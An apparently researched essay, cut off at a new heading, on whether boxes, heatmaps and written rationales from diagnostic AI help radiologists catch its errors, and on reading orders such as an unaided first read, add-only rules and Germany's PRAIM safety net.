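A confidence score indicates how certain a program's finding is. Boxes and heatmaps show where the finding is, and a written rationale gives reasons for it. Developers tend to call all of these explanations, but a radiologist can have one without the others. For example, a box around a nodule with a score of 40% gives a location and a level of confidence, but doesn't explain why the program classified the shape as a nodule rather than a blood vessel.

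In most detection products, the box is part of the answer. The network has trained on lesions that radiologists outlined, and it predicts coordinates along with a score. A heatmap usually comes from a network that has learned only to label whole images, and separate software works out afterwards which regions influenced the label. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies of such methods and found that the dominant approach was heatmaps, particularly a method called Grad-CAM. It works as follows:

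1. Near the end of the network, a stack of coarse grids records how strongly each part of the image matches various learned patterns.
2. The software calculates how much the cancer score would rise if each grid responded slightly more strongly, and uses the result as that grid's weight.
3. It adds up the weighted grids, discards negative totals and stretches the sum over the mammogram as colours.

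The map can therefore show heat over a tumour only if the tumour raised the cancer score. Even then, the heat is often in the wrong place. One study in the review used the Pointing Game, a test that counts a hit when the hottest point of the map falls inside the box a radiologist drew around the lesion. Grad-CAM scored 0.41 and two related methods scored 0.30 and 0.35. The scores were almost the same on cancers that the network had correctly identified, so the hottest point missed the lesion in roughly six to seven of every ten correct alerts. A radiologist who checks a correct alert by looking at the hottest point will often find healthy tissue there and might dismiss a real cancer. In another study in the review, two kinds of map designed more specifically for mammography did better, scoring 0.56 and 0.64.

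Methods that give reasons are more varied. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, such as how much each measured feature of a tumour added to the predicted risk of recurrence. Prototype networks compare parts of the image with examples learned in training. AsymMirai predicts a woman's future risk of breast cancer from local differences between her left and right breasts, which a radiologist can inspect directly. Language models can produce written explanations. None of the 14 studies tested whether any of these methods helped radiologists.

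### When the program flags nothing

Explanations are meant to let the reader check the output. A radiologist who sees only "abnormal" has to trust the program or search the whole image for what triggered the alert. If a box shows that the program reacted to a skin fold, the radiologist can quickly dismiss the alert. This works as long as the explanation reflects what the program relied on, the explanations for wrong answers are visibly flawed, and the reader takes the time to look.

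When the AI misses a cancer, it usually draws no box, so the radiologist has nothing to check. A heatmap for cancer should be blank, but software that rescales every map to its own brightest point will colour some patch red on any scan, even when the score is low. A heatmap for "healthy" is no more useful, because the evidence that a breast is healthy is spread across the whole breast. A written explanation can add only that the program detected no mass or suspicious calcifications, which the radiologist can check only by reading the mammogram.

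Explanations might still reduce missed findings indirectly. They could reduce the effort needed for flagged scans, leaving the reader more for the others, or help the reader learn over many cases how far to trust the program. They also help directly when the program has flagged the wrong part of a diseased scan. The older mammography software, for example, marked some cancers only in the wrong place. Its marks exposed this error, which the label "abnormal" alone would have hidden.

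### Four planted misses on chest X-rays

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether boxes help on scans without a box. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed a single lung cancer, confirmed by biopsy. The researchers excluded one radiologist from the analysis for suspecting the real purpose of the experiment.

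The researchers simulated the AI by choosing a result for each X-ray, "Normal" or "Abnormal", which appeared in the corner of the image while the experimenter read it aloud. They deliberately made 12 of the 90 results wrong, labelling four cancers normal and eight healthy X-rays abnormal. The results were the same in all three AI sessions, although the radiologists believed each session tested a different company's program.

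In one session, the radiologists were told that the AI results would not be saved. In the other two, they were told that the results would be saved, and in one of these a box also marked the suspicious region on every X-ray labelled abnormal. The table gives the radiologists' error rates, estimated with the researchers' statistical model, on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

| Session | Cancers missed, of the four labelled normal (95% confidence interval) | False alarms, on the eight healthy X-rays labelled abnormal |
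|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% |
| Label only, result kept | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% |
| Label only, result deleted | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% |
| Label and box, result kept | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% |

The wrong labels clearly caused harm. Radiologists almost never missed these cancers without AI, but they missed between a fifth and a third of them when shown a "Normal" label. The session without AI always came first, so any memory of the cases should have helped them catch the cancers in the session with AI.

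Most of this loss is probably automation bias rather than justified reliance. The sham program left four of 45 cancers and 37 of 45 healthy X-rays unflagged, so its negative likelihood ratio was 4/37, or about 0.11. This is nearly the same as the 0.1 in the earlier example, so a radiologist who was 80% sure of a cancer should again have lowered that estimate to about 30% on seeing "Normal". A 30% chance of cancer is still a strong reason for a CT scan, especially for readers who had recommended one for half of the eight healthy patients when working alone. But the radiologists did not know the program's exact error rates, only that its AUC was above 0.85.

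The benefit of the boxes is much less certain. For the four missed cancers, the screen showed only the word "Normal" whether or not boxes were in use, so any improvement must have come from the boxes on other X-rays. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes reduced the mental effort of reading flagged X-rays, which left the radiologists with more attention for the rest and made them more willing to contradict the program. The boxes may also have shown the radiologists what the program was reacting to, and seeing a few boxes around areas with no apparent abnormality would give them a reason to doubt the "Normal" labels too.

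The order of the sessions is another possible explanation. The box session came last for every reader, when they had already read each X-ray three times and had twice practised disagreeing with an AI. They probably did not remember many individual X-rays, because the gaps between sessions averaged almost four months, but they could have become better at the task or more sceptical of the labels. The order could also have biased the result the other way, if readers came to trust the programs more with each session. Reversing the order for half of the readers would have settled this. The researchers put the boxes last because a box shows the location of a suspected cancer, which could have affected later sessions.

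The sample was also tiny. Five readers and four cancers make 20 readings per session, so a fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The researchers had predicted the effect, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only occasionally (p = 0.04), but this difference was one of several they tested.

If the explanation about saved effort is right, boxes should also help less in screening. The sham program labelled 49 of the 90 X-rays abnormal, so boxes narrowed the search on more than half of them. Boxes from a screening program that flags one mammogram in ten would save far less effort. In the Taib experiment, the program outlined suspicious regions on the mammograms it flagged, but readers still lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers it missed. The experiment had no session with labels alone, so it can't show whether the loss would have been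 worse without the outlines.

The benefit of boxes is better established for cancers that the program does find. In the chest X-ray experiment, readers caught more of the correctly flagged cancers with a box than with the label alone (p < 0.001). The trainees studied by Cîrlig and colleagues made 216 changes to BI-RADS categories after seeing the AI output. Their most common reason, given for 36.6% of the changes, was that the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked. But for another 32.4%, the reason was trust in the AI, which suggests that the trainees accepted many of its suggestions without much checking.

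### Keeping or deleting the AI's result

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers when they believed the AI's result would be deleted (26.7% against 33.0%), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). They also raised fewer false alarms (80.5% against 86.0%), and the evidence for that difference was somewhat stronger (p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to disagree with a program when there is a record of it, because agreeing seems safer if the case goes to court.

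Fear of a lawsuit ought to matter more for alerts than for misses. A radiologist who overrules a recorded alert could find that decision hard to defend in court if the patient turns out to have cancer. Reporting a suspected cancer that the program did not flag carries little legal risk, and at worst leads to an unnecessary scan. Deleting the record should therefore mainly reduce false alarms. The experiment neither confirms nor refutes this, since the two reductions were about the same size (5.5 and 6.3 percentage points) and the false-alarm figure was based on twice as many readings. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and could not be sued, so a real record could have a larger effect.

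Hospitals have not settled whether to save AI output from mammograms. In an October 2026 podcast, Manisha Bahl was still weighing whether to save it, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Saving AI Output from Mammography Exams Without Causing Unnecessary Patient Worry* (2026). One consideration is the effect on patients. A mammography report that reveals a disagreement between the AI and the radiologist can affect a woman's trust, anxiety and plans for follow-up, according to EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography*, though some context alongside the AI's finding may help.

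Deleting the AI's output also harms safety, because a hospital that discovers a missed cancer cannot tell whether the program missed it too or the radiologist overruled a correct alert. A small and uncertain reduction in missed findings is a weak reason to lose that information. A hospital could keep the output for audits but leave it out of the patient's file, although radiologists might feel just as exposed if they knew about the archive.

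### Heatmaps beside wrong advice

The most favourable evidence for heatmaps comes from a 2024 experiment at a cancer centre in Milan, which Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues report in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They read each mammogram first without AI, then with an AI's BI-RADS-like category, and then with the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap, waiting at least a month between sessions. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's categories up or down by one.

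That makes 60 altered mammograms and 360 readings of them per session. In 180 of these readings, the AI's category appeared before the radiologist had decided. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists followed the wrong category in 65 of these 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and in 32 (17.8%) with them. In the other 180, the AI's category appeared after the radiologist had given a first opinion. Radiologists changed a correct category to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of these readings without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced readers gained most. When the wrong advice appeared first, they followed it in 41.7% of readings without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. On the unaltered mammograms, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps.

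Halving the rate at which readers follow wrong advice is a large effect, but the result calls for caution. Heatmaps came last of the three conditions, so the readers had probably seen the same mammograms twice before they saw a heatmap. If the same categories were wrong both times, some readers may also have learned to distrust them. The chest X-ray experiment has the same weakness, which favours the same conclusion in both studies.

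The result also depends on how the researchers created the errors. They changed the category the reader saw, but the heatmap presumably still came from the original network. When they lowered the category for a cancer, the heatmap would show a bright spot beside a reassuring category, and a reader could spot the contradiction. When a real program misses a cancer, the same failure produces both the category and the heatmap, so they agree. Heatmaps would expose far fewer of these errors.

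The percentages also don't show how many cancers were missed. They combine upward and downward shifts, for women with and without cancer. If the researchers spread the shifts evenly, about 15 of the 60 lowered the category of a cancer. Some of those, such as a shift from category 5 to category 4, would have made no difference to the patient. Following the AI therefore probably meant missing a cancer on well under 15 of the altered mammograms.

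Puzzlingly, the benefit of heatmaps is noticeably smaller after statistical adjustment. The odds of following wrong advice were 65 to 115 without heatmaps and 32 to 148 with them, an odds ratio of 0.38. The reported adjusted odds ratio was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), which would lower the rate of following wrong advice from 36.1% without heatmaps to only about 24%.

The researchers used a mixed-effects model, which accounts for some readers and cases producing more errors than others. That normally moves an odds ratio further from 1, so it can't explain why theirs moved closer. The confidence interval is also surprisingly narrow. If the 360 readings behind the two percentages were independent, the interval around 0.38 would run from about 0.23 to 0.62, twice as wide as the reported interval on the logarithmic scale these models use. The most likely explanation is that the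 model drew on more data than those readings, perhaps including mammograms with unaltered categories. In that case, the 0.56 measures something other than the drop from 36.1% to 17.8%. Both figures suggest a benefit, but neither reliably estimates its size.

Filippo Pesapane, who led the experiment, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the program found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises trainees to treat a heatmap as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance.

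Other experiments have given mixed results. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a small pilot with 15 mammograms, some readers watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, its potential, or both. Readers tended to follow both correct and incorrect suggestions whatever explanations or videos they had seen, according to a summary by the newsletter Veterinary View Box. Susanne Gaube and colleagues asked 223 physicians to read chest X-rays, with or without marks showing the basis for the advice. The marks clearly helped doctors from internal and emergency medicine but made little difference to radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarised an experiment in which visual marks improved clinicians' use of AI advice.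 The clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. Marks can therefore raise average accuracy if they lead readers to accept more good advice, even if readers get no better at catching the program's errors.

### Reasons that persuade

A written rationale gives the reader more to check than a heatmap, and it can be more persuasive. Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul asked ten readers to diagnose 100 chest cases with suggestions from language models. To vary the quality of the advice, they used GPT-5 working from descriptions that radiologists had written, which was right in 76% of cases, and the older GPT-4o working from the images, which was right in 27%. The researchers also rated the quality of each rationale out of 5.

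AuntMinnie reported that better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a model wrongly diagnosed a 50-year-old woman's chest wall mass as a synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored 4, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another, a model correctly identified mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5, and all three of the five readers who were initially wrong switched to the right diagnosis.

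Whether better-written reasons help overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose readers accept 30% of wrong suggestions and reject 30% of correct ones (both invented figures), and the odds ratios apply to each extra point of quality. One extra point would then raise acceptance of wrong suggestions to 42% and lower rejection of correct ones to 25%. If both count as errors, better-written reasons reduce total errors only when the model is right more than about 72% of the time. GPT-5 would be just above that threshold, and GPT-4o would be far below it.

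The experiment did not assign rationales at random, however. A model can most easily write a good rationale for a wrong diagnosis when that diagnosis fits the images well, and readers might have been drawn to such a diagnosis without the rationale. Some of the association between rationale quality and acceptance may therefore come from the cases. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

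A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4. The first of these three saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and the third saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

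Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. Neither the diagnosis by itself nor the list clearly improved accuracy over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors.

Their own figures only partly support this. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30.4% of readings with step-by-step reasoning. With the bare diagnosis, they did so in 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the little explanation it contained was correct. Showing the reasoning did not make readers noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed wrong answers much more often, in 63.3% and 80.0% of readings. The researchers suggest that a list makes readers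 less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it. These percentages come from different sets of cases, because the model made four errors out of 20 in the step-by-step format, five in the bare one and seven in the list.

When the model reached the right diagnosis through incorrect step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed it in 94.0% of readings, slightly more often than when the reasoning was correct (90.8%). Following it helped because the diagnosis was right, but the bad reasoning should have made them suspicious if they were checking it closely. This suggests that they were judging the conclusion more than the steps.

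Part of the step-by-step format's advantage arose because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The benefit for radiologists remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model's answers were right, but disappeared when they kept only the cases on which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The researchers point out that this second analysis discards the cases where the advice could make the most difference, so it may be too strict.

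Both experiments tested how radiologists name a disease, which is a different task from finding one. One written description in the Spitzer experiment stated that an MRI scan had revealed a mass behind the right eye, so nobody could overlook it. The nearest equivalent in everyday reading is a drafted report stating that the lungs are clear. A model could support that statement with several lines of fluent reasoning about what it had checked for and not detected, but the radiologist would have to read this extra text and still search the lungs.

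## Reading each case before seeing the AI output

Boxes and explanations help little on a scan where the AI found nothing, but an unaided first read doesn't depend on the AI's output. The radiologist reads the scan and records an opinion, then sees the AI's result and decides whether to change anything. Pesapane calls this order "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer, and Bani (2026), in *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, recommends it to pathologists.

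Scheduled unaided reading differs from an unaided first read because the radiologist never sees AI output for the cases in those sessions, so the AI can't add a finding to them. Having a second radiologist read the case without ever seeing the AI output gives the patient one opinion that the AI could not have influenced, but it takes another radiologist's time. With an unaided first read, the same person forms both the independent opinion and the final one, and may abandon the independent opinion after seeing the AI output.

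The argument for reading first has three premises:

1. The radiologist searches as fully as they would if no AI output were coming.
2. When the radiologist is right and the AI is wrong, the radiologist keeps their opinion.
3. When the radiologist is wrong and the AI is right, the radiologist changes it.

An ideal reader would reach the same conclusion whether they saw the AI's result before or after reading the case, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio either way. The order matters only if real readers search less after seeing the result, or stay too close to whichever opinion came first.

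### When the radiologist and the AI disagree

In an invented example, a program flags 90 of 100 cancers. A radiologist working alone finds 75 of those 90 and five of the other ten. The four combinations are then:

| | AI right (flags the cancer) | AI wrong (misses the cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right (finds it)** | 75 cancers: no conflict | 5 cancers: found if the radiologist keeps the finding |
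| **Radiologist wrong (misses it)** | 15 cancers: found if the radiologist accepts the alert | 5 cancers: joint misses |

The first read protects the five cancers in the top right, provided the radiologist holds on to them. It does nothing for the joint misses. If *k* is the share of their own findings that the radiologist keeps when the AI is silent, and *c* is the share of correct alerts that they accept, then:

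cancers found = 75 + 5*k* + 15*c*

A radiologist who always makes the right choice finds 95 cancers, one who always defers to the AI finds 90, and one who never changes their mind finds 80, the same as without AI. With these numbers, sticking to the first read can prevent at most five missed cancers but can cause up to 15, so a first read that made radiologists ignore the AI would cause more misses than it prevented. The opposite would be true if the AI missed many cancers that the radiologist could find.

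On healthy scans, radiologists who stick to their own first reading are less likely to raise a false alarm when the AI flags something harmless, but more likely to raise one when the AI has correctly cleared a spot that worried them.

Human readers sometimes dismiss correct findings that only the AI made. In the experiment reported in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, AI replaced the second reader for past mammograms from two NHS centres, and 22 human readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also dismissed its flags for some women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds or at the next round.

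### Readers who rarely revise

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders. They recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to read 40 X-rays of dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to see the output, and could then revise their answers. The output gave a confidence percentage for every finding, with a red triangle beside those at 60% or higher. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

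The eight readers who read each case before seeing the AI output changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. Judging by the published percentages, they added roughly one in ten of the findings that the AI had flagged and they had left out, and dropped about one in 40 of their own findings that the AI had not flagged. They kept nearly all their own findings, as premise 2 requires, but they also did not add most of the findings that only the AI had flagged, whether right or wrong.

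Reading first reduced agreement with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who read first reported it in 65% of their final answers, compared with 71% for those who saw the AI output from the start. But the two groups missed almost the same share of findings overall (17% and 16%). Fogliato and colleagues separately analyzed findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, where the reference standard is most reliable. When the AI had missed one of these, those who read first missed it 25% of the time and the others 27%, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

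The order mattered more for findings close to the AI's threshold. Of the findings that the AI rated at 55–59%, just too low for a triangle, radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20%, and those who read first reported 25%. For findings rated at 60–65%, which had a triangle, the figures were 48% and 40%. Seeing the output from the start thus made radiologists' reports depend more on whether a finding had a triangle. This effect came mostly from less serious findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%), perhaps because radiologists look hard for life-threatening disease regardless of the AI output.

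The experiment was small, and Fogliato and colleagues had estimated only a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. The experiment also could not test premise 1, because no group worked without AI and the form asked about every finding by name, so nobody could fail to consider one.

One likely reason for the few revisions is that reconsidering a finished judgement takes effort. The radiologists who read the X-rays before seeing the AI's output often spent little time on it. They rated it useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, though chance could explain the difference.

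### Reading order in Milan and Nijmegen

Radiologists in the Milan experiment by Pesapane and colleagues resisted the AI's influence much less. Reading first made almost no difference, according to figures reported by AuntMinnieEurope. The radiologists adopted the AI's altered category in 33.9% of readings when they saw it after making their own decision and in 36.1% when they saw it before.

However, with 180 readings in each order, the experiment was too small to establish this. Even if every reading were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 12-point reduction in the error rate with reading first to an 8-point increase, or from about a third lower to a fifth higher. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect was at least about 14 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the readings came from only six radiologists.

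The two percentages also measure different things. The 36.1% includes readings in which the radiologist would have picked the wrong category anyway. The 33.9% is the share of readings in which the radiologist gave up a correct first opinion, apparently out of all 180, including those where the first opinion was wrong. If first opinions were as accurate as the unaided readings of unaltered mammograms (86.2%), about 155 were correct, and the radiologists gave up 39% of those.

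The rate may have been higher in Milan (39%) than among the veterinary radiologists (one in 40) because the tasks differed. In Milan, the AI's advice differed from the original by a single BI-RADS category, which is a small change to accept, while the veterinary radiologists had to reverse a yes or a no. Of the cancers that the AI missed in the Taib experiment, readers found 71% alone and 39% with the AI visible. If they had recorded an opinion first and then dropped one finding in 40, they would have reported about 69%. At the Milan rate, they would have reported 43%, barely more than the 39% they found with the AI visible and no first read.

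Another experiment on tissue samples falls between these two. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct earlier estimate about 7% of the time. The AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one, and more so under time pressure. But after two weeks, the experts had probably forgotten most of their first estimates, so the study is weak evidence about how firmly people hold an opinion they have just recorded.

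*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment on mammograms, from Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms three times, in random order and at least 18 days apart. In one session, they had no AI. In another, they immediately saw the AI's category for the whole examination but had to click a button to see marks on suspicious regions. In the third, both the category and the marks appeared immediately. The researchers deliberately included many examinations on which the AI did badly.

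| AI output | Sensitivity on cancers the AI missed | Readings that caught the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 22 of 81 |
| Category at once, marks on request | 19.8% | 16 of 81 |
| Category and marks at once | 12.3% | 10 of 81 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with nine missed cancers read by nine radiologists. None of the differences in sensitivity met the researchers' threshold for significance, although the pattern suggests a benefit from delaying the marks.

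There is also reason to doubt that the delay caused the difference. The program rated all of these cancers as low suspicion, and it drew no marks on examinations with that rating. For these mammograms, both AI sessions therefore gave radiologists the same information, a "low" rating from the start and no marks, and clicking the button in the on-request session would have added nothing. Radiologists may have caught six more of the cancers in that session by chance, or because they read more independently throughout it.

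Neither AI session included a true unaided first read, because the category was always visible. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to request the marks, and three of those seven would also have liked to request the category. Gommers did not test hiding the category until the reader requested it, and knew of no study establishing when the overall score should appear. The European Society of Breast Imaging also acknowledges in *ESR Essentials* that the best way to implement AI in screening is unknown.

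### Letting the AI only add findings

If radiologists can't be relied on to keep correct findings after seeing the AI's output, an add-only rule can require them to. Under this rule, they may add findings after the first read but not remove any. The software can enforce this by locking the first opinion or by showing its output only after the radiologist has passed the scan as normal. A finding from the first read then stands unless another person rejects it.

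An add-only rule guarantees premise 2, but a radiologist who is not allowed to act on a missing mark will recall some healthy women unnecessarily. The rule also makes premise 3 depend on human judgement, because someone has to decide whether to accept the AI's additions.

Several screening programmes apply the rule to the whole team by running the AI after two radiologists have finished. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the Hungarian programme mentioned earlier, in which an arbitrator reviewed the AI's alerts. According to Gommers, the number of cases going to arbitration more than doubled. Gommers thinks the additional cancers detected don't justify the extra work where radiologists are scarce.

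In the GEMINI study, the AI flagged 1,345 examinations, or 12.4%, for an additional human review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that these reviews led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 cancers, about one per 1,000 women screened. The reviewers dismissed more than half of the flagged examinations after checking the women's earlier mammograms. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 examinations and still detected ten of the 11 cancers.

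### The safety net in the German PRAIM study

In PRAIM, the alert came earlier, during the individual radiologist's read. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use software with AI. At least one did so for 260,739 women.

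The software had a safety net for the examinations that the AI rated most suspicious. It worked as follows:

1. The radiologist read the mammogram without any marks.
2. If they reported something suspicious, no alert appeared, and the case went to a consensus conference as usual.
3. If they passed it as normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious region outlined.
4. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

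The AI rated 3,959 examinations (1.5%) as suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists had already judged 2,233 of these normal, so they were shown the alert. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. These diagnoses made up 12% of all cancers found in the AI group, or one for every 11 alerts shown. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the group.

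Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably too strong, because every woman had a second radiologist, who might have reported the cancer anyway. But the comparison between groups suggests that most of the gain was real. After adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. That difference of 1.0 per 1,000 is slightly larger than the 0.8 per 1,000 found after alerts. Women were not randomly assigned, so the comparison depends on the adjustment.

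Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. At the time of publication, nobody knew how many of those women had cancer. The researchers planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up, which would show how much harm results when premise 3 fails.

The safety net appears only when the AI rates an examination as suspicious, so it cannot catch a cancer that the AI misses. Any protection against omission errors had to come from the unaided read beforehand, and for most women that read was not truly unaided. The software tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as "normal", including any with a cancer it had confidently missed, and radiologists could see this tag in the worklist before opening the images.

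The published counts allow a rough check on whether the label did harm. Among examinations tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found 16 more in the AI group. That would be a loss of 0.06 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI, far less than the safety net recovered.

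These are raw counts, and the difference is borderline statistically significant. Radiologists also chose which software to use, sometimes after seeing the tag, so the groups were not alike. Among women tagged normal, they recalled slightly more in the AI group than in the other group (1.2% against 1.1%), which is hard to reconcile with the tag making them less suspicious. The figures are consistent with a small amount of automation bias but don't establish it.

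### The cost in reading time

Reading first does not necessarily take longer. In the veterinary experiment, the average time per X-ray was about 190 seconds in both groups, although individual speeds varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The radiologists who read first still felt that the AI sped them up less, rating the gain in speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

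Small delays add up in screening, where a read takes 30 to 60 seconds according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Gommers estimates that a Dutch screening radiologist reads almost 270 examinations a day. If opening and checking the AI's output took five seconds per examination, it would take more than 20 minutes a day.

A safety net adds little reading time overall because it appears rarely. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither an alert nor a tag. Averaged over all the women in the AI group, the extra 69 seconds add about one second per woman, not counting the consensus conferences that followed.

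The larger drawback is losing the time that AI would otherwise save. Radiologists in PRAIM took a median of 16 seconds to read examinations tagged normal. If hiding the tag raised this to 30 seconds, a radiologist with 270 examinations would spend about 37 more minutes a day. This is an upper estimate, because examinations tagged normal are easier and would be quicker to read even without the tag. Some of the time saved may also come from radiologists searching the images less, which an unaided first read is meant to prevent.

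### When the first read becomes a formality

Radiologists can learn about the AI's result before the first read, most obviously from a tag like PRAIM's, but also from a worklist sorted by suspicion or a separate list for low-risk examinations that need only one reader. Hospitals can't always hide this information, because a scan with a suspected brain haemorrhage has to move to the top of the queue.

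The reading order may also depend on an instruction that nobody enforces. As Gommers describes, radiologists in the Capital Region of Denmark are supposed to evaluate the mammogram themselves before looking at the AI's marks. After the region introduced AI, cancer detection rose by 17% and false positives fell by 32%, but these results can't be attributed to the reading order because the AI also decided which examinations got one reader and which got two.

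Software that hides all AI output until the radiologist enters an opinion still can't ensure that they search the image first. The form in the veterinary experiment started with every finding set to "no" and a likelihood of 0%, and about three quarters of the likelihoods stayed at 0%. Many of those answers were presumably considered, since most of the findings were absent, but a hurried reader could have produced the same record by clicking straight through. Because cancer is rare in screening, a radiologist who enters "normal" each time and waits for an alert will almost always seem to have read correctly. Such a reader would still catch many of the cancers that the AI flags, but would miss those it doesn't flag, which the unaided first read is meant to catch.

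A study could test Premise 1 by having the same radiologists read similar cases with and without AI output to follow, then comparing their first opinions. If they find fewer cancers when they know AI output will follow, the first read has already lost part of its value. The veterinary experiment had no group without AI, and PRAIM did not compare the same radiologists' first opinions under the two conditions, so neither can show how thoroughly people search when they expect a second look.

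## Scheduled reading without AI

In scheduled unaided reading, radiologists read some of their cases without AI at any stage. A department could switch the AI off every Tuesday, for the first hour of each session or for a random tenth of cases. Random selection gives the fairest comparison with aided reading, because the patients who come on Tuesdays may differ from the rest. But the software then has to show when the AI is off, or the radiologist may mistake missing AI output for a negative result.

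Departments might schedule reading without AI to keep radiologists from losing skill. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, warned that clinicians who are used to AI may perform worse than they did before they had it if a cyber-attack suddenly takes it away.

Another aim is to restore vigilance. A radiologist who has lost no ability may still have got into the habit of searching less carefully, and a period of unaided work could break it. Unaided sessions can also show a hospital how well its radiologists read without AI, which it can't tell from aided results.

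For the practice to reduce missed findings, three premises have to hold:

1. Steady use of AI makes radiologists less skilled or less careful.
2. Regular unaided work prevents or reverses this.
3. The benefit carries over to the cases they read with AI.

The third premise matters most because most cases would still be aided. A radiologist might read 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 10% of them unaided. If seven in every 1,000 women have cancer, close to the total of screening and interval cancers in MASAI, the 500 unaided examinations would contain about 3.5 cancers and the 4,500 aided ones about 31.5. This example assumes that the AI flags 90% of cancers, raises the radiologist's sensitivity on flagged cancers by 10 percentage points (an invented figure), and lowers it on unflagged ones by 32 points, as in the Taib experiment.

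In the unaided examinations, the radiologist finds 0.11 more cancers a year by avoiding automation bias but misses 0.32 more without the AI's help, for a net loss of about 0.2 a year. In the aided examinations, automation bias causes the radiologist to miss about one cancer a year. The schedule therefore has to prevent about a fifth of those misses to make up for the net loss.

### AI-free days in Polish colonoscopy clinics

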